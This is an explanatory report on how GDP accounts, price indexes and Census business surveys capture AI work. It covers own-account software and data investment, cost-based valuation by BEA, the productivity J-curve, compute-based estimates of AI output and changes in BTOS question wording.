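National accountants do count some of what a firm makes for itself. If the product is an asset that the firm expects to use for more than a year, they record it as own-account investment, which is part of GDP. Suppose the pump maker's staff use an AI model to write a program that compares each new contract with the company's standard terms, and they plan to run it for several years. The program counts as investment, but the comparisons it makes don't, just as the paralegal's drafts didn't. If the staff had the model compare the contracts without writing a program, statisticians would have no asset to count.

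Many employees now use AI to write code, so this exception covers a good deal of AI work. But when software isn't sold, statisticians usually value it by adding up what it cost to make, and AI can lower that cost a lot.

### Software, research and data

BEA has counted software as investment since 1999 and research and development (R&D) since 2013. According to BEA's *NIPA Handbook*, the manual for the US accounts, R&D covers spending to develop or improve products and to produce them more efficiently. R&D also includes software that a firm writes to sell copies. Programs that a firm writes only for its own use are own-account software. The rules don't depend on who or what does the work, so they also apply when AI developers use their own models for research.

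The 2025 SNA adds data to the list of assets that count as investment. The 2008 edition, which the US accounts still follow, treats the cost of producing data for one's own use as a current expense. *Toward Economics Statistics On* (Santiago Calderón 2026), a BEA working paper, estimates that US businesses and governments invested $875 billion in such data in 2024, up from $205 billion in 1997. Counting this investment would have raised GDP growth by an average of 0.07 percentage points a year between 2002 and 2024.

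Work on data counts as investment only if it produces or improves the data. According to the UN Statistics Division, analysing data to obtain insights produces something else. If an AI model turns the pump maker's old paper service records into a database, the company has made an asset. If the model then searches the database to find out which valves fail most often, the search is a service that the company uses up, and the accounts leave it out unless it is part of a research project.

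### AI as a type of software

The 2008 SNA doesn't mention AI. For the new edition, the experts revising it endorsed a guidance note, *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts* (DZ.7), by the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts. The note classes AI as computer software and proposes showing it as a separate "of which" item within that category. It defines AI as a computer program operating a system that can recognise, reason, communicate and predict in a way that emulates people.

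The working group also excluded training data from the value of AI that a firm builds for itself, because the 2025 SNA counts data as an asset too and statisticians might otherwise count it twice. Suppose an insurer spends $2 million preparing examples of past claims and $1 million building a model that learns from them. The insurer is recorded as having $2 million of data and $1 million of AI software. A company selling such a model would set a price that covered both costs, and if the insurer had bought it for $3 million, the whole amount might appear as AI software. AI investment therefore looks smaller when firms build models themselves, even though total investment is the same.

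Some statistical offices doubted that they could make these distinctions. The Advisory Expert Group on National Accounts' *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the National Accounts* (2022) summarises 48 replies to its draft. Ten respondents opposed the rule on training data, largely for practical reasons, and ten opposed listing AI within a separate software class. The United States accepted that class but thought it probably could not separate software from databases in practice. Germany said this separation would be "entirely arbitrary" with current sources. It added that better business surveys might improve the figures on software that firms buy, but probably not on software they produce for themselves, which makes up an especially large share of intangible assets.

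The new category may therefore reveal little about in-house AI, even after countries adopt the 2025 SNA. It also won't change GDP, since AI programs already count as software. *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts* (Strassner 2024), a presentation from the IMF's statistics department, lists experimental estimates of the value of AI software as a high priority for future work.

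How a firm pays for AI also affects whether it counts as investment. A firm that makes regular payments without a long-term contract is buying a service, so the pump maker's monthly subscription is intermediate consumption. A licence can be an asset if the firm expects to use it for more than a year and takes on the risks and rewards of ownership. A single payment for several years' use is a good indication of this. If the pump maker paid a domestic provider $30,000 upfront for three years' use, GDP could therefore rise by $30,000, whereas three annual payments of $10,000 for the same service would add nothing.

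### How long does an AI asset last?

Market evidence suggests that language models lose value faster than ordinary software. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where application developers buy access to models from many companies. The typical leading model version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96 percent within a year. National accountants usually assume that software loses between 33 and 55 percent of its value a year. The working group had expected that some AI systems might last much longer than ordinary software, because they would become more valuable as they learned from new data.

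The versions worked as well as before, but newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the share they lost. The market was also growing so fast that a typical leading version still on sale after a year earned about as much as before. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily. In translation, where customers may have had less reason to switch, the leading versions' share did not decline.

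A pump maker that trains a model to read its own contracts could keep using it for the same job after better models come out, although another firm might pay very little for it. If the company replaced its model every nine months, the model would not last long enough to count as an asset, and statisticians would treat the cost of building it as an ordinary expense.

### BEA's three cases

In the paper that introduced the $25 code generator, Highfill and colleagues also compare two ways for a telecommunications company to get an AI-enabled customer service application.

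A company can pay a software firm $100 for software. The software firm uses $20 of rent, electricity and other inputs, so it adds $80 of value and its suppliers add $20. The purchase counts as investment and adds $100 to GDP.

The company can instead build the application with the staff and equipment it already has. In this example, the research behind the AI is worth $50 and the software another $50. BEA records both as investment, so GDP is again $100. All of the matching income appears as the telecommunications company's operating surplus, even though no customer has paid it anything. The staff's pay was already in the accounts as a cost, so when statisticians decide that the staff were making an asset, output rises by $100, pay stays the same, and surplus rises by $100.

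In the code generator case, the $100 the customer pays for the finished program is investment, and the $25 fee the software company pays the AI provider is an intermediate input. The fee is the AI provider's value added, made up of $20 in pay and $5 of surplus.

None of these cases covers a company that uses a rented code generator to build software for its own use, which is probably now very common. In that case, what appears in the accounts depends on how statisticians value the software.

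### Estimating the value of software that nobody sold

The SNA prefers market prices, but BEA values all own-account software at cost.

Take a manufacturer with ten programmers, each of whom costs $200,000 a year. This consists of $120,000 in wages, $30,000 in benefits and other labour costs, $30,000 in purchased inputs and $20,000 for the use of computers and other capital. BEA works with whole industries rather than single firms, but its method would treat these programmers as follows:

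1. Multiply the number of programmers and systems analysts by their average wage, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of occupations. The result is $1.2 million.
2. Halve it, on the assumption that they spend about half their time developing new or improved software. This leaves $600,000.
3. Add benefits and other labour costs, based on their usual ratio to wages in the industry: $150,000.
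4. Add purchased inputs, based on their usual ratio to labour costs, which comes mainly from the Economic Census: $150,000.
5. Add the cost of using capital, including depreciation: $100,000.

Investment is therefore $1.0 million. (For firms whose business is designing software, BEA also subtracts the wages of programmers who write custom software for sale, because it has already counted those sales.)

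BEA's estimates of own-account software are rougher for the most recent quarters because it extrapolates them from employment in four computing industries, including software publishing and data processing. If software publishers lay off staff, the first estimates will be lower for the whole economy, even if manufacturers have kept all their programmers.

To get a quantity, BEA divides spending by its price index for custom software. The index is a weighted average of the price of packaged software and an index of input costs, mainly programmers' wages. BEA adjusts the input costs for productivity, mostly using a Bureau of Labor Statistics index of multifactor productivity (also called total factor productivity). Without that adjustment, a pay rise for programmers would raise the estimated price of software even if they had become more productive.

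This method has not changed much since AI coding tools appeared. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced a new price index for the software that consumers buy, but no change to how BEA estimates the software that firms write for themselves.

### The same software from fewer programmers

Now suppose five of the programmers leave, and the other five use AI tools costing $50,000 to produce the same software. Half of their time costs $500,000, and the tools bring the total to $550,000. Recorded investment falls by 45 percent, although the company has just as much new software as before.

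BEA might record even less, because it estimates purchased inputs from their past ratio to labour costs. Its estimate would not reflect spending on the AI tools until it updated that ratio. With half as many programmers, the estimate would fall to $500,000. The table compares BEA's estimates with a full count of the costs in other cases, ignoring any change in prices or pay.

| | Software produced | Investment if every cost counts | Investment estimated from programmers' pay |
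|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten programmers without AI | 100 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Five programmers with $50,000 of AI tools | 100 | $550,000 | $500,000 |
| Ten programmers with $100,000 of AI tools | 200 | $1,100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Twenty office staff with $50,000 of AI tools | 100 | $350,000 | $0 |

Replacing these programmers lowers GDP in the kettle economy, whereas replacing the support team left it unchanged. If the company sells as much as before and every cost is counted, GDP falls by the $450,000 drop in recorded investment until the programmers who left find other work. The company's profit still rises, but by less than it saves on pay, because the accounts now record the asset it makes at a lower value.

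The lower figure may be right in current dollars. If any firm could now produce this software for $550,000, competition would probably push its market price towards that level, and statisticians would record $550,000 for a purchase too. But the estimated quantity is wrong unless the price index also falls by 45 percent.

BEA's index is unlikely to do so. If programmers' pay rises by 3 percent and the productivity adjustment subtracts 1 percent, the input-cost part of the index rises by about 2 percent. A general productivity index would barely change if programmers could suddenly write twice as much. The price of packaged software would therefore have to collapse to make up the difference. Otherwise, BEA would report that the company's real investment had nearly halved, and it would report almost no change in the table's third case, where ten programmers write twice as much software.

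The productivity of in-house programmers is therefore largely an assumption that BEA builds into the price index. Nobody measures how much software they write.

The amounts at stake are modest so far. FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, which uses BEA data, puts own-account software at $97.4 billion in 2024, or about 0.3 percent of GDP. If recorded investment in own-account software fell by half in one year while firms produced as much of it as before, GDP growth would be understated by less than 0.2 percentage points. This investment grew by 10 percent in 2023 and 5 percent in 2024. BEA estimates it from the number of programmers and their pay, so the slowdown doesn't show whether firms were writing less new software.

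### Employees who aren't programmers

The table's last row shows a company where twenty office staff, who cost $150,000 each, spend a tenth of their time building lasting software with AI. That time costs the company $300,000, but BEA's estimate is zero because it counts only the work of programmers and systems analysts. An accountant who builds a program to match invoices with deliveries has made the same kind of asset as a programmer who builds one. Many such programs are probably short-lived, though, and those shouldn't count as investment.

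BEA's proposed method for data shows how it might include other occupations. Santiago Calderón estimates each occupation's "involvement rate", the share of working time spent producing data assets. The calculation starts with a list of occupations likely to produce these assets and uses the number of online job advertisements that ask for relevant skills, such as digitising records. The rate is 90 percent for data entry keyers, 30 percent for accountants and auditors, and 25 percent for paralegals and legal assistants. BEA multiplies the rate by pay and adds an allowance for other costs.

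Applying this approach to software would help, but it might still miss a lot of occasional programming because Santiago Calderón sets any rate below 10 percent to zero. If most accountants spent 5 percent of their time building programs, the estimate would count none of that time, however many accountants there were.

The data estimates have the same weakness as the software estimates. Suppose BEA applies the 25 percent rate to the pump maker's paralegal, who earns $60,000. The accounts would count $15,000 of that pay, plus other costs, as investment in data. If AI takes over the work, the $15,000 disappears from the accounts, even if the company's contract records are as complete as before. Replacing the paralegal leaves GDP unchanged under the present rules, but could lower it slightly once BEA adopts the 2025 SNA.

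AI's own costs would enter these estimates slowly. To account for costs other than labour, BEA plans to use the ratio of output to labour costs in two computing industries, averaged over ten years. If AI replaced many workers in those industries, the ratio would rise, but in the first year the average would reflect only a tenth of the change. The price index for data would also adjust gradually, because it uses a five-year average of productivity growth in the same industries. These delays could affect GDP more than similar delays for own-account software, because own-account data is a far larger item.

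### The productivity J-curve

When a company's staff write software that statisticians don't count as investment, the company first looks less productive than it is, because statisticians count the hours worked but not the software produced. Later, when the software saves work, the company looks more productive than it is, because statisticians don't count the software among the resources it uses.

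Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson apply the same reasoning to a much wider range of spending in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a new general-purpose technology, a firm may have to redesign its processes, retrain its staff and develop new products. National accountants count little of this as investment, even when the benefits last for years. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, roughly in the shape of a J.

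Suppose a company produces 100 a year. Some of its staff then spend three years reorganising its work around AI, and it produces only 95 a year with the same total hours. In effect, it invests the other 5 in better processes. Its full output is still 100, but statisticians count only 95, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent. After three years the company has invested 15. If an ordinary return on that investment, including an allowance for wear, is 20 percent, the new processes should yield 3 a year. The company then produces 103, and measured productivity rises more than 8 percent from its low point. If the reorganisation is counted as an asset, total factor productivity never changed, because the extra output is a normal return on the investment.

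The error in measured productivity at any time is the difference between what firms invest in uncounted assets and what they earn from them. If the company kept investing 3 a year and earning 3 a year from earlier projects, the two would cancel out. Measured productivity is too low mainly when this kind of investment is growing fast, as it may be now.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that including the uncounted assets that accompanied computers and software would put US total factor productivity 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. Most of the relevant investment took place before firms began using generative AI, so the estimate doesn't show how large AI's effect might be.

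There is some evidence of a J-curve for AI as well. In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, a US Census Bureau presentation, Jarmin reports that researchers found one in AI adoption and productivity among American manufacturers, using the bureau's surveys of factories and their management practices. The theory predicts a dip followed by a rise, but a factory could also produce less for a while because the new system kept breaking down. That would be a real loss, with no hidden asset to offset it. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know what the staff were doing during the dip and whether that work later raised productivity.

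Statisticians have widened the definition of investment before to deal with a similar problem. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, recall that the economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers had produced no visible productivity gain. Economists took about 13 years to agree that information technology had contributed a great deal to US growth. They came to agree partly because firms bought more computers and researchers had more years of data. It also helped that BEA began counting software as investment and that price indexes for computers improved.

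The J-curve applies to only some in-house AI work. The time that the pump maker's staff spend redesigning how the company handles contracts may create a lasting asset that is missing from the accounts, but the contract reviews that the model then carries out don't create one. A firm that replaces its paralegal with an AI subscription and changes nothing else has made hardly any hidden investment, so its measured productivity should rise at once.

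## Can price statistics register work that AI makes cheaper or better?

Statisticians build price indexes from what sellers charge, so an index can register cheaper work only if someone sells that work.

Suppose the pump maker used to pay its law firm $100 to review a contract and now has an AI model do it in-house for $10. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks law firms what they charge when it compiles the producer price index, but it doesn't ask the pump maker what a review costs, because the pump maker doesn't sell reviews. If the law firm still charges its other clients $100, the index of legal fees doesn't move, even though the pump maker's cost has fallen by 90 percent.

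The index still measures lawyers' fees correctly, and it will fall if law firms cut their fees to compete with AI. The problem arises when statisticians use it to calculate how much legal work other industries get for their money.

### Offshoring bias

Price statistics missed a similar saving when American manufacturers began buying more of their parts abroad. In *Offshoring Bias in U.S. Manufacturing*, Houseman, Kurz and colleagues studied the years 1997 to 2007, when imports rose from under 17 percent to 25 percent of the materials manufacturers used.

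The Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks domestic producers' prices in one survey and import prices in another. Each follows a particular item at a particular company over time. If a manufacturer stops buying a $10 domestic part and imports the same part for $6, neither survey registers the $4 drop. The old supplier still charges $10 in the domestic survey, and the new part has no earlier price in the import survey, so its record starts at $6. Adding new suppliers to the surveys sooner wouldn't solve the problem, because statisticians still wouldn't compare the new supplier's price with the old one's.

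Houseman and colleagues correct for this with a formula from the economists Diewert and Nakamura. If the cheap supplier had no customers at the start of the year, it simplifies to:

true price ratio = (1 + *i*) × (1 − *s* × *d*)

Here *i* is the price rise for both suppliers' existing customers, *s* is the share of purchases that moves to the cheap supplier, and *d* is its discount. Suppose lawyers' fees rise by 3 percent, and manufacturers move a fifth of their contract reviews to AI at a 90 percent discount. The ratio is 1.03 × (1 − 0.18), or about 0.84. The average cost of a review has fallen by about 16 percent, while the fee index has risen by 3 percent.

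Industry case studies and the business press put the discount at 30 to 50 percent for parts from developing countries such as China. On that basis, Houseman and colleagues estimate that official figures overstated annual growth in manufacturing's real value added by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, out of a reported 3 percent, and annual growth in total factor productivity by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Outside computers and electronics, the error may have accounted for a fifth to a half of growth in real value added.

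Switching to AI can save a firm more than switching to a Chinese factory could, but the bias in price statistics also depends on how much work moves to AI, so a 90 percent saving adds little bias while few firms have switched. In-house AI work is also harder to price than an imported part. Statisticians could in principle ask manufacturers what they pay on average for a part, wherever it comes from. But a pump maker with an AI subscription pays one fee for contract reviews, customer emails and everything else its staff use the model for, so it may not know what a review costs.

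### Where the missing saving goes

BEA calculates an industry's real value added by double deflation. It deflates the industry's output with one price index and its purchased inputs with others, then subtracts real inputs from real output. If the price index for an input is wrong, the industry's real value added will be wrong.

The kettle maker in the earlier example sold kettles for 1,000 and paid 300 for materials and 100 to an accounting firm. It then replaced the firm with an AI service that costs 10. Assume the AI does exactly the same work and no existing supplier changes its prices. The table shows real value added at the old prices, both if statisticians miss the saving and if they record it as a 90 percent fall in the price of accounting.

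| | Before AI | Domestic AI, saving missed | Domestic AI, saving recorded | Imported AI, saving missed | Imported AI, saving recorded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kettle maker | 600 | 690 | 600 | 690 | 600 |
| Materials suppliers | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Accounting firm or domestic AI provider | 100 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Real GDP | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 900 |

If statisticians miss the saving, the kettle maker appears to use far fewer inputs, and its measured real value added grows by 15 percent. If they record it, they find that the kettle maker uses as much accounting as before and the AI provider produces what the accounting firm used to. Recording the saving moves 90 of value added from kettle making to AI. Real GDP is 1,000 either way, because households bought the same kettles.

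With a correct price index, value added also shifts from the kettle maker to the AI provider when the service improves but its price stays the same. Errors in the index largely cancel in the total, but not exactly, because BEA averages old and new prices in its calculations and draws on many imperfect sources.

If the kettle maker runs a free model on its own computers, it now does its own accounting with hardly any extra inputs. There is no AI provider to credit with the gain, so the official figures are right to credit the kettle maker. A missing price therefore distorts industry figures more when firms buy AI services than when they run AI themselves.

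### Where errors don't cancel

The table's last two columns show why imports are different. A foreign AI provider's output isn't part of domestic GDP, so nothing offsets the error in the kettle maker's inputs. Real GDP falls by 10 percent if statisticians record the saving, because the country now imports accounting it used to produce, but by only 1 percent if they miss it. The kettle maker's owners still have the money they saved, but it came from a cheap import, not from higher production at home. Countries that buy most of their AI from American companies could mistake this kind of gain for productivity growth.

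For the exporting country, the error is in the opposite direction. If an American provider doubles what foreign customers get for the same total spending, US real exports should double. If the price index stays flat, measured real exports don't change, and measured US real GDP is too low.

Investment goes directly into GDP as well, so an error in the price of software or of newly trained AI models affects the total, as it does with programs that firms write for themselves. (For an imported server, the error can cancel after all, if statisticians make the same mistake in the prices of investment and of imports.)

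Consumer purchases matter most if AI replaces people who sell to households. In SemiAnalysis's example of the 50-cent will, a price index that tracks only lawyers' fees would make real spending on wills appear to fall by more than 99 percent, even though the household still gets one. Economists have long known of a milder version of this problem, called outlet substitution bias. The consumer price index misses much of what shoppers save when they switch from a local store to Walmart.

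### Measuring AI by its electricity

Korinek and McKelvey try to get around the lack of prices for AI work by estimating how much of it US data centres produce. They use projections of AI data centres' electricity use, along with the types of chip installed and the power each type draws, to calculate how many hours the chips run. They then value those hours at the price of renting similar chips. This gives US spending on AI computing of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. A separate estimate based on chip sales is roughly similar after they adjust for its wider geographic coverage.

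They assume that half the computing goes to training and research and half to inference (running finished models for users). There is hardly any data on the real split.

For inference, they use the lowest price per million tokens at each level of capability on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That price falls by about 97 percent a year. But models also write longer answers, using about 2.2 times as many tokens each year, so the estimated price of AI output falls by 94 percent a year. For training, they use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given standard falls by about two thirds a year. With these deflators, real inference output grew about 39-fold in each of 2024 and 2025, and real training output grew about ninefold.

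Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, estimate that "AI GDP" was $250 billion in 2025. This consists of $110 billion of training and $164 billion of AI services, minus $23 billion for electricity and labour. They estimated the sales of AI services by multiplying the cost of the computing behind them by 1.5, because they did not observe those sales directly. In real terms, they estimate that AI GDP grew by about 2,600 percent in each of the two years. They attribute more of the growth in AI output to better algorithms than to new data centres or better chips.

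At that rate, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, roughly the size of the whole US economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. Users consume more of it largely because it has become much cheaper, and many of the extra tokens are probably worth very little to them. The estimate may be a reasonable guide to how fast AI capacity is growing, but it doesn't show that people value AI output 27 times as much as they did the year before.

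Korinek and McKelvey's deflator treats models with similar benchmark scores as equivalent. They warn that people use overpowered models for simple tasks and use AI where it brings only marginal benefits. Their upper bound on the effect on real GDP growth, 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 in 2025, does not adjust for this waste.

Official price data show a much smaller decline than these estimates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026) for data processing and hosting fell by less than 1 percent between December 2025 and April 2026, to 122.7 (December 2000 = 100). At Korinek and McKelvey's rate, the price of AI inference would have fallen by about 61 percent over those four months. The official index also covers ordinary web hosting and many other services, so it should fall much more slowly. But if AI inference made up even a tenth of the industry's sales,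 a 61 percent fall in its price would have lowered the index by about 6 percent, with other prices unchanged.

### Have economists heard this before?

Economists have repeatedly found that statistics understate the gains from new technologies. Korinek and McKelvey cite Jerry Hausman's 1999 finding that the official index of telephone prices had overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because it left out mobile phones. Later research found that official price indexes for semiconductors understated how fast prices fell.

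When productivity growth slowed in the 2000s, some economists suspected that statisticians were missing the output of the internet. According to Korinek and McKelvey, David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf (2016) and Chad Syverson (2017) concluded that the mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the slowdown. They also found that it didn't match the pattern across countries, as it would have if missing digital output were the cause.

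Korinek and McKelvey accept this conclusion but argue that AI may turn out differently. The gains from better chips and free websites were limited by how much people could do with them, whereas AI could replace people. If AI can do most office work, and eventually physical work, human time would no longer limit how much the economy gains or how much statisticians might miss.

This argument gives good reason to think AI's effects could be larger, but weaker reason to think statisticians would miss them. As in the kettle economy, output per hour would jump if AI replaced many office staff and firms sold as much as before, even if the price index for AI were wrong. Korinek and McKelvey themselves expect that AI's growth might start to show in headline statistics "potentially abruptly". They worry partly that central banks and finance ministries would have had no warning.

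They also expect that once AI competes directly with workers, buyers will compare its price with wages, and the price may fall more slowly or even rise. That would make statisticians' job easier, since an outdated price index causes the smallest errors when prices are steady.

The contrast with earlier technologies is also less sharp than they suggest. Computers replaced typists and bookkeeping clerks as well as helping other workers, yet economists found only modest measurement errors. Their reply is most persuasive for work that people sell directly to households, such as tutoring or tax preparation. Households could move a large amount of spending from human suppliers to AI, and a price index that followed only the human suppliers would miss most of the gain.

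### How US agencies price AI and software

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) usually follows the price of the same product from month to month. *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, explains why this once worked fairly well for software. When a company released a better version, it discounted the old one, and the discount lowered the index. Now many customers subscribe to a product that keeps changing under the same name, so there is no old version to discount. BLS makes no explicit quality adjustment for consumer software, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis has used the BLS index without adding one.

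Software companies have raised prices while adding AI features. *Goldman* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that Microsoft raised the monthly price of its personal 365 subscription by 30 percent in January 2025, and that Intuit raised the price of QuickBooks by 45 percent that August. Inflation statistics count such increases as pure price rises. But part of the increase may pay for more output, because the companies have to cover the cost of computing each time a customer uses the AI.

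Between November 2025 and March 2026, the price index that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses for consumer software rose at an annual rate of 73 percent, after falling by about 5 percent a year for decades. Barbarino and colleagues attribute part of the rise to flash drives, which became more expensive because AI data centres had increased demand for memory. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the index, groups flash drives with software, although BEA's spending category excludes them. Without flash drives and other blank media, the index rose at an annual rate of 52 percent.

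Successive AI models improved by an average of 39 percent on a range of benchmarks over the four months. If a quarter of that improvement carried over to consumer software, quality-adjusted prices rose at an annual rate of 22 percent. If half of it did, they rose by about 1 percent. Nobody has measured how much of the improvement carried over, so it is unclear which estimate is closer.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has tested statistical models that would adjust cloud computing prices for features such as memory, storage and processor speed. These could help price statistics account for cheaper hardware, but they would not adjust for a better AI model running on the same chips.

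BEA has also changed how it measures some consumer prices. Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026) reports that revisions due on 30 September covered software, legal services and investment advice. The consumer price index for legal services was last published in September 2024. BEA considered the unpublished figures it had used since then too erratic, so it chose to replace them with producer prices for the legal services that households buy. The new prices should be more reliable, but they still measure what law firms charge, so they won't register the saving when a household has AI write its will.

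BEA's new method for measuring investment advice could hide AI's effect altogether. According to FXStreet (2026), BEA will estimate the quantity of advice from the total hours worked in the industry. Suppose AI lets advisers serve the same clients in half the time, for the same fees. BEA would then record half as much advice at twice the price. Because the method estimates output from hours, measured output per hour could never rise.

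AI's effects on price statistics are currently easiest to see where it raises prices. O'Trakoun (2026), in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, finds AI's effects mostly in producer prices, including semiconductor prices, because businesses make most of the investment in AI.

### Do industries that use AI charge less?

Highfill and Samuels studied the link between AI use and prices without needing a price for AI itself. They compared the quarter of US industries that used AI most, according to Census Bureau surveys, with the rest, and estimated how prices in 2022 and 2023 differed from what earlier trends would predict. The heavy users' prices grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly, relative to other industries. Labour accounted for about 1.1 points of the difference and materials for about 0.2 points.

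The timing makes it doubtful that generative AI caused this, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022. The results also don't fit well with AI replacing office work, which one might expect to affect the cost of workers with degrees most clearly. The estimate for those workers was not statistically significant, while the estimate for workers without degrees was larger and highly significant. Before 2022, pay for workers without degrees was only 9 percent of the value of output in the industries that used AI most, compared with 19 percent elsewhere. Wages in low-paid jobs rose unusually fast after the pandemic, which would have raised costs more in restaurants and warehouses than in software companies, with or without AI.

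The data also could not show an important kind of saving, because BEA assumes that every industry pays the same price for a given input, such as legal advice. If pump makers found a much cheaper way to get contracts reviewed, the price they appear to pay for legal services would not change.

Highfill and Samuels call for data on how much each industry spends on AI, and for AI price indexes that hold quality constant. These would greatly improve the figures for AI that firms buy. But statisticians still couldn't price the pump maker's contract reviews without also knowing how much AI it takes to replace an hour of a lawyer's time.

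## What do business surveys ask about AI, and what do they miss?

Statisticians can learn about the pump maker's contract reviews more directly by asking the company. The main official US survey that does this is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. It is a good guide to how many firms use AI, but a poor one to how much work AI does for them or who used to do that work.

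### How BTOS works

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year, divided into six panels of about 200,000. The bureau contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business gets a request every 12 weeks. The sample includes employers of all sizes in most industries outside farming and government. Each business answers for all its domestic operations, so the pump maker would give the same answers whether its lawyers worked in the factory or in a separate office.

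The survey is voluntary, and most businesses don't answer it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the response rate at around 10 percent for a 12-week period in which 117,000 businesses replied. To compensate, the bureau gives more weight to replies from the kinds of business that respond least, grouped by state, industry and number of employees. This can't correct for differences within those groups. If small law firms that use AI are more willing to answer than small law firms that don't, the published rate of AI use will be too high. The adjustment is also coarse for larger employers, because it puts a business with 25 employees in the same size group as one with 25,000.

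### Two changes of wording

When the bureau added AI to BTOS in September 2023, it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The pump maker might well have said no, since it uses its AI model to check contracts, not to make pumps. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording referred to production rather than simple tasks like drafting emails. On 17 November 2025, the bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions" instead.

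The reported rate jumped from 10 to 17 percent, according to Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a review for the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation. Nearly all of the jump must have come from the new wording. A government shutdown had stopped the survey for six weeks just before the wording changed, so some of the increase could have been new use during that gap. But Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, calculates that use had grown by 3.9 percentage points over the previous year. At that pace, it would have risen by less than half a point in six weeks.

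In Allen's figures for five large industries, the change had the largest proportional effect in manufacturing, where the rate of reported AI use rose 159 percent, from under 5 percent to about 12 percent. The smallest increase was 47 percent, in professional services. Most manufacturers that used AI apparently didn't think of it as part of producing goods. For two years, the official figure probably left out most of the manufacturers that used AI only for office work.

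The bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, this time because of an executive order. Willison (2026) quotes the new version in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The question now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. Its examples also changed from mostly technologies, such as machine learning, to mostly uses, such as data analysis, coding and customer service.

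The share of businesses reporting AI use barely changed after the survey adopted the new name. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's compilation of BTOS results, shows 24.6 percent using AI in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the next two. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of businesses now answer "do not know", up from about 10 or 11 percent in late 2025. Nobody has shown that the new name caused this increase. The unfamiliar term may also have discouraged some respondents from answering yes while the more practical examples prompted others to do so, which would leave the total about the same.

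### Counting firms or counting workers

Between December 2025 and early May 2026, the BTOS rate stayed between 17 and 20 percent. It then rose through the summer to 24.6 percent in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October. Businesses seem to have predicted this fairly well. In the winter, their plans to use AI implied a rate of 22 percent within six months, and the July rate was just under that.

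AI use varies widely by industry. In the spring, 39.7 percent of businesses in the information sector (which includes software and publishing) and 33.9 percent in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14 percent of retailers. These figures exclude businesses that operate in more than one sector. Many of those are presumably large, and large firms use AI more, so the sector rates may be somewhat low.

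The table combines Willison's averages of the six surveys up to early October with Allen's figures on the size of American firms.

| Employees | Firms that use AI | Share of all firms | Share of all employees |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–49 | 21–24% | 95% | 27% |
| 50–99 | 28% | 2.6% | 8% |
| 100–249 | 34% | 1.5% | 10% |
| 250 or more | 41% | 0.9% | 56% |

The headline rate gives every firm equal weight, so it mostly describes very small firms. A bakery with three employees counts as much as a bank with 100,000. Weighting each size group in the table by its number of employees gives a rate of about 34 percent.

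Even that is probably too low. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts AI use in the winter of 2025–26 at 18 percent of firms, or 32 percent weighted by employment. Only around 30 percent of firms with at least 250 employees said they used AI then. The weighted rate could be higher than the rate for these large firms only if the very largest of them used AI much more than the rest.

Weighting firms by employment is better for judging how many jobs AI might affect, but it doesn't measure how many people use AI. If a retailer with 50,000 employees uses AI only in its legal department, the weighted figure includes all 50,000.

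### Why other surveys report more use

Goldschlag found estimates of the share of American businesses using AI in 2025 that ranged from 9 to 78 percent. Surveys of workers tend to fall between these extremes. Allen compares BTOS with two other surveys from late 2025:

| Survey | Who answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Businesses of all sizes | 18% of firms use AI |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | 41% of workers use generative AI for work |
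| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | 78% of workers are at firms that use AI, and 54% at firms that use language models |

The difference in firm size between the surveys seems to explain less of the gap in their results than Allen supposes. Allen thinks the most important reason for the gap is that the surveys sample and count different things, and large firms do make up 27 percent of the executives' survey and only 2 percent of BTOS. But weighting BTOS by employment raises its figure from 18 to 32 percent, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap.

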